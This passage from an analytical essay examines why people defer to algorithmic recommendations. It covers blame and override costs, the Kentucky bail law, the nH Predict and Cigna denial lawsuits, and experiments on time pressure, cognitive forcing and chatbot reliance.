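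Other employees pretend to rely on AI when they don't. For *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success*, Enriquez (2026) interviewed 50 middle managers, some of whom claimed that a tool had written their error-free drafts when it had failed to produce anything coherent. Employees also face pressure not to use AI. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report, knowing whether the employee had used AI. They trusted 68% of employees who had not used it and 24% of those who had. If a company counts an employee's AI queries but her supervisor distrusts AI, she might send the queries, write the report herself and say so. The company's usage figures would then suggest that she had relied on AI when she hadn't.

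## Blame, targets and the cost of overriding a tool

An insurer can leave its claims reviewer free to overrule the software and still make agreeing with it the safer choice for her. Suppose she has read a file and thinks there is a probability q that the recommendation is wrong. If she follows it and it is wrong, the error costs her F. If she overrides it and it was right, her own error costs her O. Overriding also costs her c, the burden in the checking rule, whether or not she is right. She does better to override when

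q > (O + c) / (F + O)

The table shows how sure she has to be in some made-up situations.

| Situation | F | O | c | She overrides if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame for both errors, free override | $100 | $100 | $0 | 50% |
| The software takes most of the blame | $20 | $100 | $0 | 83% |
| Override needs a written reason | $100 | $100 | $3 | 52% |
| Written reason, but auditors rarely find errors | $5 | $5 | $3 | 80% |
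| Override annoys the supervisor who has to approve it | $100 | $100 | $50 | 75% |
| Override makes her miss a target | $100 | $100 | $120 | Never |

In the first row she overrides the software whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. In the last row she follows a recommendation she knows is wrong, although nobody has ordered her to.

### Cover against blame

The best evidence on blame comes from Kentucky, where judges decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant must post money to leave jail before trial. A court officer phones the judge, describes the case, and gets a decision within minutes. Officers also score each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested. The score used from March 2011 was based on 12 yes-or-no questions, with a pending case, for example, adding seven points (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*). Officers told judges only whether the total was low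 (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24).

In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but made no recommendation for high-risk ones. Officers calculated the risk score the same way before and after the law. Albright (2025) used this change in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it.

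The recommendation followed directly from the risk level, so a judge who already knew that a defendant was "moderate" learned nothing more about him from hearing that the law recommended release for moderate defendants. If recommendations work only by informing judges, the law should have had no effect, and any rise in releases of these defendants would mean that something other than the judges' estimate of the risk had changed.

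Albright's explanation is blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. If the judge keeps a harmless person in jail, nobody can, because someone in jail has no chance to show that he would have behaved. In Albright's model, judges therefore compare two costs to their reputation:

cost of release = chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct

cost of money bail = chance that the defendant stays in jail × cost of jailing him

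Suppose half of the defendants who face money bail stay in jail, and a judge rates the downside of jailing someone at 20 and the blame for a released defendant's misconduct at 100. The average downside of money bail for the judge is then 10, so the judge requires it whenever the risk of misconduct is above 10%. If the recommendation halves the blame, because the judge can now point to the legislature, the threshold rises to 20%. A defendant with a 15% risk whose score stayed the same would have to post money in May but not in July.

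Albright tested this on about 131,000 cases. Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Afterward, that share rose 15 percentage points relative to the share for high-risk defendants, an increase of about half.

High-risk defendants are a rather different group, so Albright also compared people just on either side of the cut-off. A defendant with a score of 13 is much like one with 14, but after June 2011 only the defendant with 13 came with a recommendation. Release without money bail was then 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cut-off than just above it. Some of this gap had other causes, because judges heard "moderate" for one defendant and "high" for the other, and those just above the cut-off were more likely to have a felony conviction. But both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points.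 Subtracting that leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation.

The estimate needs one more correction because the law also made judges consider the risk level, which they could previously ignore. Some of the change may have come from judges who were hearing it for the first time. To estimate how many, Albright looked at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides. The label there shifted decisions by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using risk levels in about 80% of cases. With this correction, the recommendation raised release without money bail by between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Judges released without money bail only 16% of defendants with a risk score of 14, so this is a relative increase of 30–40% for cases near that score. McKay, writing about an earlier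 version of the paper, gives 50%.

Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Any judge could see without a label that they were low-risk. The share of them released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

These results make it hard to argue that judges simply learned something about the defendants, but they don't prove that blame was the reason. A risk level ranks defendants without showing how often those rated moderate miss court, and some judges may have inferred from the law that "moderate" was safe enough, though this is less plausible for a first-time misdemeanour. Other judges may have followed the recommendation, regardless of blame, because they thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy. Albright's direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. For example, judges in New York City routinely said in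 court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In another version of its abstract, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* attributes the effect more loosely to a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which is about as much as the data support.

A recommendation can also raise the blame for disagreeing with it (O in the formula). Albright cites the district attorney in Milwaukee, who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Part of the criticism was that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. The same bail would presumably have attracted less criticism without a risk assessment.

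Whoever sets the cut-off decides which choice gets this protection. About 90% of Kentucky's cases fell in the low and moderate bands, but judges had been releasing only 32% of those defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched what judges were already doing. The legislature chose 14 because it wanted fewer people in jail. It could have used the same scores to recommend money bail for nearly everyone, and that might also have protected judges from blame.

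### Reasons and approvals

A Kentucky judge who disagreed with the recommendation had to give a reason, but saying "flight risk" to the officer on the phone was enough. If 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants were released without money bail before the law, and the law added 15 points, judges were still overriding the recommendation in roughly half of the cases it covered. So a recommendation can change many decisions even when judges often override it, at least when overriding it takes only a few words.

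But the requirement began at the same time as the recommendation, so Albright's estimate includes any effect the requirement had. That effect was probably small, but a judge with a long list of calls may have found it easier to agree than to think of something to say.

Suppose the claims reviewer has to fill in a form to justify each override, which takes ten minutes and costs her $3 on an ordinary day. Under the checking rule, the form lowers the benefit of a check from $3.00 to $2.91, so she should still check. It also barely changes how sure she has to be before she overrides, as the third row of the table shows. The effect is this small only because an error costs her $100. If auditors rarely find errors, so that each one costs her $5 on average, the same form means she has to be 80% sure the tool is wrong before she overrides it. She would then hardly bother to check, but she might still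 notice an error in passing and let it go because of the form. An insurer that worries about this could shorten the form or find more of the errors.

When a reviewer needs her supervisor's approval to override the software, each override takes longer, and the person who writes her appraisal learns of every disagreement. Approval can protect her if the supervisor reads the file and sometimes agrees with her, because they then share the blame for a wrong override. If he treats every request as a nuisance, her cost of overriding, c, may be $50 or more, and she will keep quiet unless she is very sure. Two insurers with the same written procedure could therefore have very different override rates.

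Asking for reasons only when people disagree saves time, because most recommendations are right. If a reviewer handles 100 claims and overrides five, and each reason takes a minute, she spends five minutes on reasons. If she also had to justify the 95 agreements, she would spend 100 minutes. A compromise is to ask for a reason on one agreement in 20, picked at random after she has decided. This adds about five minutes, and she knows she might have to explain any agreement. She may just learn to write "consistent with file", so someone would have to read the reasons.

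An agency could quite easily measure how much having to give a reason deters staff from overriding a tool. It could show all staff the same recommendations and require only a randomly chosen half to justify disagreeing.

### Targets tied to a prediction

A target can discourage people from overriding a tool even if it never mentions overrides. The best-known example is nH Predict, a program that the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth uses for patients in skilled nursing facilities. It predicts how many days of care a new patient will need by comparing them with a database of about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a 2026 article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of health insurers.

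InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts a report by the health news site STAT that UnitedHealth managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the program projected. HEALTH CARE un-covered adds that this was the 2023 target and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

A 1% margin on a projected stay of 20 days is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, staff who approved even one extra day would have missed it. If it applied to an average, they could have approved a few extra days. For example, a care coordinator with 50 patients projected to stay 20 days each, or 1,000 days in total, could approve ten extra days among all of them. After that, she could keep one patient longer only by sending another home early.

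No program can predict individual recoveries this closely. Even if the predictions were right on average, many patients would need more days than projected and many would need fewer. A coordinator who followed patients' actual needs could still meet an average target if these differences cancelled out. But if her patients happened to be sicker than predicted from the database, she would miss the target and look like a poor performer even though her decisions were right.

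A target like this also hides the program's errors. If staff end stays on the projected day, recorded stays will closely match the projections, and a manager could take this as proof that the program is accurate.

UnitedHealth disputes the main accusation. Becker's reports in *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, said the tool is not used to make coverage determinations. On this account, the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and staff decide coverage by Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms. Even if this is true, it does not settle whether staff were free to disagree with the tool, since a person who makes every decision herself can still have a strong reason to choose the projected number of days.

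The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The complaint alleges that patients who appealed such denials of coverage won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

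The first figure covers only denials that patients appealed, so it isn't the program's error rate, though people often quote it as one. Out of 10,000 patients denied care, about 20 would appeal and 18 would win. The other 9,980 denials could be mostly right or mostly wrong, and patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't. The 0.2% appeal rate matters more for the staff's incentives. If almost nobody appeals, staff almost never have a wrong denial come back to them, while an extra day of care counts against their targets immediately.

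Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the families' claims but let them sue for breach of contract. The insurance documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make claim decisions, and the families say that UnitedHealth used AI instead. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce records on how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who recommend care after a hospital stay. The records must go back to November 2017, before UnitedHealth began using the program in 2019. The magistrate judge reasoned in the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) that any change in incentives, discipline or denials around 2019 bears directly on the case. She deferred the question of whether the program made coverage decisions.

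The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This fits the families' account, but naviHealth's arrival may also have changed other things, such as the staff, the rules and the targets. To separate the program's effect from these, a researcher could compare nursing facilities with inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth handles similar claims without nH Predict. But UnitedHealth does not have to hand over its policies for those facilities, because the court found them irrelevant to the contracts.

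The case will not produce answers soon. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of other patients. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

### Denials in about a second

The dispute over Cigna is about how quickly its doctors sign off on the claims that its PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") software picks out for denial. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* cites a report by the news organisation ProPublica that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

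At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At six minutes each, the time the reviewer in the earlier examples takes, the same claims would take 30,000 hours, or two months' work for nearly 90 full-time doctors. Cigna would have had to hire those doctors or deny fewer claims. Few of the claims could have received careful reviews, because if even one in 50 had taken six minutes, the average would have been over seven seconds. The average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular claim, since the doctors allegedly signed in batches.

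A doctor who signs a batch agrees with the software on many claims with a single action. To disagree about one claim, she has to find it, open the file and remove the claim from the batch. So c is high compared with the effort of agreeing, even if her manager would be happy to see an override. A law that requires a doctor to review each denial does not change this if signing the batch counts as a review.

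Quick sign-offs would be less worrying if the software caught only obvious mismatches, such as a test that the plan never covers for the patient's diagnosis, because a doctor might then have little to add. The speed figures don't show whether the denials were correct. Finding out would require reviewing a random sample of the denied claims to see how many Cigna should have paid.

The plaintiffs say that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that Cigna's decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke the federal law on employee benefits.

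In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed part of the suit but let the rest go ahead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). He also accepted that three of the plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet. Another plaintiff left in August 2026, and the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) recording his departure mentions two who remain. Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026) reports that they asked the court on 30 October to approve a class of 3 million members.

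### The case for discouraging overrides

If most overrides are mistakes, an institution has good reason to make them harder. In a large mid-Atlantic city, bail judges see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain, and they often override the recommendation for both low-risk and high-risk defendants. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that most of these overrides were mistakes.

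A lenient judge releases riskier people, so more of them will miss court or get arrested again, even if she is good at telling who is dangerous. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, the comparison is with the 80 whom the algorithm scored as safest. The judge had detained some of those 80, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. But cases reach judges more or less at random, and other judges released more of the defendants with similar scores, so the researchers estimated the missing outcomes from the behaviour of released defendants across judges.

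Judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The result held for different definitions of misconduct and groups of defendants, but it comes from a working paper that had not been peer reviewed.

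The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, at similar risk scores and for similar-looking defendants, so a manager couldn't identify them by counting overrides. They had similar demographics, politics and years of experience, although fewer had worked in law enforcement. They differed in how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race.

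Requiring a form or an approval step would discourage overrides by both stronger and weaker judges. It would mostly stop bad overrides if judges were surest when they were right, but the study does not show that they are. The weaker judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, and a judge who was confident in that mistake would fill in the form and detain the defendant anyway. Restricting overrides by judges with poor records would probably work better, but this requires enough cases per judge to measure the record, and few workplaces have an outcome as clear as a missed court date.

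Some of the bad overrides may have been attempts to avoid blame. The weaker judges became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as overreaction to a vivid event. Albright points out that the reaction would also make sense if such events draw public attention to lenient judges. Fear of blame would then lead judges to override the algorithm when it recommends release, and discouraging overrides would not address that fear. Because the comparison holds each judge's release rate fixed, a judge who was equally strict all year out of fear would not do worse on this measure, but one who became stricter after bad news would.

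The argument for deference is much weaker for the insurers. Judges in the bail study are legally meant to release people who will not commit misconduct, and the algorithm predicts exactly that. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, nH Predict estimates a patient's length of stay from other patients' records, but the medical question is what this patient needs. The estimate may often match the need, but checking would require following patients after discharge, for example by counting how many were readmitted to hospital.

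### Justified and defensive deference

Suppose the claims reviewer follows the software on 98 of 100 claims. Her override rate doesn't show whether she does so because the software is usually right and she has nothing to add, or because she has learned that disagreeing gets her into trouble.

One way to tell whether a worker trusts the software or is deterred from overriding it is to ask for her opinion separately from her decision. Before she decides, she records whether she thinks the recommendation is right, and nobody who rates her can see the answer. If she disagrees with 12 recommendations but overrides only two, something is deterring her from overriding the other ten. If she disagrees with two and overrides both, she probably trusts the software. She may be careless when her opinion has no consequences for her, so an independent reviewer should reread some of the disputed files.

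A stronger test would change the stakes without changing the information, as Kentucky did by accident. UnitedHealth could show all its coordinators the projected stay but stop evaluating a random half of them against it. If that half approved longer stays than the rest, the target had been shortening stays. Comparing the health of the two groups' patients would then show whether the extra days were useful or wasteful.

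It also helps to look at which recommendations people override. If the software is right on 99% of simple dental claims and 80% of complicated surgical ones, a reviewer who knows this and follows it on its merits should override the surgical recommendations far more often. If she overrides about 2% of each, she is probably not thinking much about whether the software is right.

Why someone defers to a tool is a separate question from whether they should. A Kentucky judge who released a harmless defendant only because the legislature would take the blame still made a good decision, and many judges in the bail study made worse ones because they sincerely disagreed with the algorithm. If the software is better than its users, agreeing with it out of fear may still improve the results.

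A reviewer's reason for following the software matters when the software gets worse. Suppose a change in billing codes makes it wrong on 30% of surgical claims instead of 20%. A reviewer who followed it because it was usually right will override it more often once she notices. One who followed it to stay out of trouble may notice just as quickly but change nothing, so the insurer won't be able to detect the problem from her override rate.

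## Whether people given more time rely less

A reviewer who follows the software to stay out of trouble won't check more claims just because her deadline moves. A reviewer who skips checks for lack of time might, and her employer can give her time by cutting her caseload or extending her deadlines. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. People accept wrong output because they lack the time to check it.
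2. If they have more time, they will spend it on checking.
3. Checking will reveal the errors.
4. The extra time will stay free for checking.

In the earlier workload example, a reviewer with 120 claims a day let 4.8 errors through. If the insurer hired a second reviewer and gave each of them 60 claims, they would have time to check every claim, and if they did, 2.4 errors would get through in total. But if each of them still checked one claim in three and spent the remaining time on something else, hiring the second reviewer would not reduce the total from 4.8.

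Experiments can test three of the premises. The fourth, that the time stays free, needs different evidence because it depends mostly on what employers do with that time.

### A few more seconds per decision

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, asked 47 crowd workers to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. Participants saw ten facts about each student, such as past failures and absences, together with an AI's prediction. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, in blocks of nine. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction, so a participant who looked at the facts had good reason to disagree.

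Participants accepted 52% of these planted errors when they had 10 seconds and 33% when they had 25, so the extra time removed about a third of the overreliance. Rastogi and colleagues had found in a pilot study that 25 seconds was about enough for the task. Hiding the clocks in the alien puzzles reduced overreliance by a similar proportion. Lack of time seems to cause some of the overreliance in both tasks, but most of it remained without time pressure.

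The size of the effect is uncertain. Each person saw only two planted errors at each time limit, and the estimated gain of one percentage point per extra second has a confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8. Some of the remaining overreliance may come from misplaced trust, because the researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate when only 58% of its predictions in the test were right.

Participants also could not move on to the next student until the time ran out, so they gained nothing by answering early. Even so, only 15 of the 47 said they frequently used all the time allowed. A claims reviewer who finishes early can close the claim and go home sooner, so she has less reason than the participants did to spend spare time checking.

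The planted errors were probably easier to catch than a real tool's errors. The AI's accuracy implies that it also made seven errors of its own in the other 28 cases. It had used the same ten facts as the participants, so these errors presumably involved students whose records suggested the wrong outcome. Participants disagreed with the AI in only about 10% of those 28 cases, whatever the time limit. Even if every disagreement had been about a real error, they would have caught no more than about 40% of the seven. Giving staff more time is therefore unlikely to help them catch such errors.

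### More time for the doubtful cases

An employer who can't give staff more time for every case could give them more for the cases where the tool's confidence is lowest. Suppose a reviewer receives 120 claims a day, six of them with wrong recommendations, and has time to check 40. She catches 60% of the errors in the claims she checks. If she picks the 40 at random, they contain two of the errors on average, and she catches 1.2. If the software instead selects the 40 claims with the lowest confidence, and these contain five of the errors, she catches three in the same amount of time.

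Rastogi and colleagues worked out when this is the best use of a fixed amount of time. For a decision with two options, the accuracy of a person working with an AI is

P(AI right) × P(person agrees, if AI right) + P(AI wrong) × P(person disagrees, if AI wrong)

More time should make people disagree with the AI more often when it is wrong, but it may also make them disagree when it is right. The researchers assume that extra time improves decisions, or at least does no harm, when the AI's confidence is low, and that it does not improve them when the AI's confidence is high. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to give high-confidence cases the minimum time and use the remaining time for the others.

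They tested this plan on 479 people with the same student task. This time the AI used only seven of the ten facts, so participants had information that it lacked. It was unsure about 20 of the 40 students. The last column of the table shows how often people were right about the students for whom the AI was both unsure and wrong.

| Group | Seconds per student | Right, all students | Right when the AI was unsure and wrong |
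|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Equal time | 18 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| More time when the AI was unsure | 25 if unsure, 10 if confident | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Same, and told whether the AI was confident | 25 if unsure, 10 if confident | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Extra time alone hardly helped. Among students the AI was unsure about, people given 25 seconds per student caught 37.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 36.4% for people given 18 seconds for every student. People who got the extra time and were also told that the AI was unsure caught 43.8%. No group was told this without also getting extra time, so the information alone may have caused the improvement.

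People who worked without the AI had the same 25 seconds for these students and were right 61.8% of the time, so seeing a wrong prediction lowered accuracy by about 24 percentage points. This is hard to reconcile with the premise that people overrely because they lack time, since 25 seconds was often enough to get the answer right without the AI.

The plan also made people agree less often with the AI when it was confident. When they had only 10 seconds for such a case, they agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 88% in the equal-time group. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that people came to distrust the AI because they spent most of their time on its weakest cases. The effect was smaller when people knew why the time varied, so an insurer that tried this should tell its reviewers the reason.

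Some errors would remain under any such plan. When the AI was confident and wrong, people working without it were right only 29.8% of the time, which is worse than chance, evidently because the same facts misled them.

### Ten or thirty minutes with a chatbot

A few seconds may be too little time for people to change how they work. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a longer task, with either 10 or 30 minutes to do it. Participants played members of a city council. A company that had contaminated the local water offered to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had to write an essay defending their decision on the offer, using seven documents that included a leaked cost estimate, a campaign pamphlet and a government brochure on the chemical. In a pilot without a time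 limit, people took 20 minutes on average.

Some participants had a chatbot for the whole task. Others had it only for the first third of their time, only for the final third, or not at all. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had all seven documents loaded. An essay earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement about whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors.

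| Chatbot available | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

People who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays when given 10 minutes, but people who began alone wrote the best ones when given 30. The extra time raised scores by three or four points for those who began alone and by about one point for the others. This difference in gains is the best-supported result (p < 0.001).

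People who had the chatbot throughout did not rely on it less when they had more time. Zhi and colleagues matched each sentence of an essay with the most similar sentence in the chatbot's responses and counted the words they shared. Among participants whose essays overlapped with the responses at all, shared words made up 50.7% of the essay with 10 minutes and 49.2% with 30. The share of participants with any overlap rose from 64% to 85%, so the average over the whole group rose from about 32% to 42%. This measure also counts words that any two texts about contaminated water would share, and the researchers report no baseline. Still, the results don't suggest that people used the extra 20 minutes to replace the chatbot's wording with their own.

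With 30 minutes instead of 10, people who had the chatbot throughout made only 0.07 more arguments that were absent from its responses, while people without it made 2.10 more. Those with the chatbot also opened fewer documents while writing, an average of 2.42 compared with 3.63 for those without it. These figures are evidence against the premise that people will spend extra time on checking, because opening the documents was the obvious way to check what the chatbot said about them and the participants had nothing else to do.

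The participants may have had little reason to check the chatbot, however. Zhi and colleagues never saw it misrepresent a document in their testing, and participants' pay apparently did not depend on the quality of their essays. Under the checking rule, a person who notices that a tool is always right has no reason to check it, even with time to spare. The experiment therefore shows how much people relied on the chatbot, but not whether they overrelied on it or would have caught its errors.

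The order of work seems to matter more than the amount of time. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot for the first ten averaged 4.51 and those who had it for the last ten averaged 5.77, although both groups had the same amount of time with and without it. One explanation is that when people start with a summary, it determines which documents and arguments they go on to consider. People who start alone have already formed their own views when they get the chatbot, and they can use it to find what they missed. Eight people in the late group had argued only against the company's offer before they got the chatbot. They then added an average of about two arguments in favour of the offer that also appeared in the chatbot's responses.

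Working alone first only helped when people had enough time for it. In the 10-minute condition, people who got the chatbot for the final third had less than seven minutes to read seven documents and start an essay before it became available. They scored lowest of all, and 38% of them described making little or no use of the chatbot. An employer who tells busy staff to think before they open the chatbot, without giving them more time, may get worse work than before. Cao and colleagues found that people followed the AI less when they had little time to reconsider, which suggests the same danger.

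At 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout saw an average of 6.73 valid arguments in its responses but put only 4.42 in their essays, while people without it found 5.12. Someone who listed everything the chatbot offered would have beaten the average unaided writer on this count, so copying too much does not fully explain the weaker essays. Having the chatbot seems to have made people put less work into the whole essay, including using what it told them.

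People who had used the chatbot throughout also remembered less. After 30 minutes, they could summarise about two of the seven documents, compared with three for people who had worked without it. Somebody who barely remembers the documents would struggle to notice when a chatbot gets one wrong, so early use may also make later checks less effective.

The result needs to be replicated before workplaces act on it. It comes from one task in one session, and participants used a model that newer ones have surpassed. A language model graded the essays, although one researcher scored 100 of them by hand and mostly agreed with it. At 30 minutes, none of the pairwise differences in essay scores between groups was statistically significant. The gap between 4.51 and 5.77 is about twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Zhi and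 colleagues therefore have better evidence that early access reduces the benefit of extra time than that it worsens essays written without time pressure.

### Making people stop and think

If people don't use extra time to check a tool's output, a designer can try to make them. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist or a compulsory pause before a diagnosis interrupts a doctor's first impression.

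Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs with 199 crowd workers. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended replacements and explained them, but it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of cases. One design made people decide before they saw the recommendation. Another made them wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. The third hid the recommendation until they clicked a button.

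When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people in the forcing designs agreed with it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw its recommendation and explanation at once (p = 0.003). For the whole decision, including the replacement, the rates were 26% and 30%, a difference that could be due to chance.

When the AI was wrong, forcing recovered only part of the accuracy people lost by using it. They chose the right ingredient in 27% of these cases, compared with 8% without forcing and 49% for people who had no AI. Forcing did not clearly improve accuracy across all meals (57% with forcing and 56% without). These averages imply that when the AI was right, people were right somewhat less often with forcing, at about 67% compared with 72%. Forcing reduced overreliance, but it seems to have increased underreliance too.

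Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three designs, even though the wait adds 30 seconds and the button adds almost no time. With roughly 45 people per design, they could easily have missed a difference, but the result doesn't support the idea that the extra time itself helped. All three designs let people look at the meal before they saw an answer, which may be what helped.

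People disliked the designs that helped them, and those who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Employees who find a forced pause annoying may try to get around it, for example by entering a random first answer to make the recommendation appear. The designs also improved accuracy on the whole decision mainly for people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, these people's accuracy rose from 2% to 11%, while other people's rise from 3% to 6% could be chance. Both groups got better at picking the ingredient.

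Having to wait for an algorithm's answer may still help people in some tasks. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, asked whether people make better use of an algorithm that takes longer to answer. *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020) reports that in online and in-person experiments with simple visual recognition tasks, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less when the algorithm was slower. In interviews, they said they used the wait to think about the task and to compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

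A delay can also change how good the advice looks. According to *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human* (2020), people regard prediction as easy for an algorithm, so they don't take a slow answer as a sign of careful work. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) summarises the earlier paper as finding that people judge slow algorithmic predictions to be less accurate and rely on them less. A drop in overreliance after a delay might therefore come from distrust rather than extra thought. Distrust can't explain all of Park's results, because it would also have made people follow the good algorithms less. But it could explain a result like Buçinca and colleagues', where people were less accurate when the AI was right.

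Delays also affect how people judge chatbot responses. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), people's judgments of quality varied with how long they had waited, even though all the responses came from the same model. A company that slows its chatbot down to make staff think should check whether they reject only more errors or more correct answers too.

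How people use a pause may matter more than how long it lasts. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a text as the first step of each writing task. A design that focused on the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Participants thought a different design, built around "what if" questions, was more helpful, so asking staff which design they prefer would be a poor way to choose one.

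### From experiments to caseloads

None of these researchers reduced employees' caseloads or set aside time for review and then counted the errors they caught. Their participants were mostly crowd workers who would not do the task again. With more time, employees might learn over several months which of the tool's outputs to check, or they might get used to the slower pace and check no more than before. In the alien puzzles, people kept hurrying after the clocks were removed, which gives some reason to expect that employees would not check more.

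An insurer could test this by giving randomly chosen teams 60 claims per reviewer per day while the others keep 120, and planting the same share of wrong recommendations in both groups. It should run the test for months and count right and wrong overrides separately, because reviewers with more time may also reject more good advice. It should also log how long each reviewer has each claim file open. If the reviewers with fewer claims don't open more files, lack of time did not stop them from checking. If they open more files but catch no more errors, they need better information about the claims or more skill at reading them.

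A third set of teams could have 60 claims and decide each one before the software shows its recommendation. Zhi and colleagues' results suggest that these teams would gain the most from the extra time. A fourth set would keep 120 claims and also decide before seeing the recommendation, which would show whether deciding first does harm when people are still in a hurry.

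## Whether time saved by AI tools stays free

An employer usually has to hire more staff to cut caseloads, but a tool might free time for checking instead. Suppose the claims reviewer needed eight minutes per claim before the insurer bought its software, so she handled 60 claims in a 480-minute day. The software cuts this to two minutes, and checking its recommendation takes the six minutes saved. She could check every recommendation without working longer or handling fewer claims.

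This works only if the insurer still expects 60 claims a day. Otherwise the argument for giving people more time fails at its fourth premise, that the time stays free for checking. The time she has to check each claim is

minutes for checking = 480 / claims per day − 2

Doubling her output from 60 claims to 120 cuts her checking time per claim from six minutes to two. The drop is two-thirds rather than half because each extra claim also needs two minutes of processing.

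The person who saves time may not be the one who has to check the work. If one employee drafts letters with AI and a colleague approves them, the writer saves time but the colleague has more to read. The saved time helps with checking only if the writer takes over some of the reviewing.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product.

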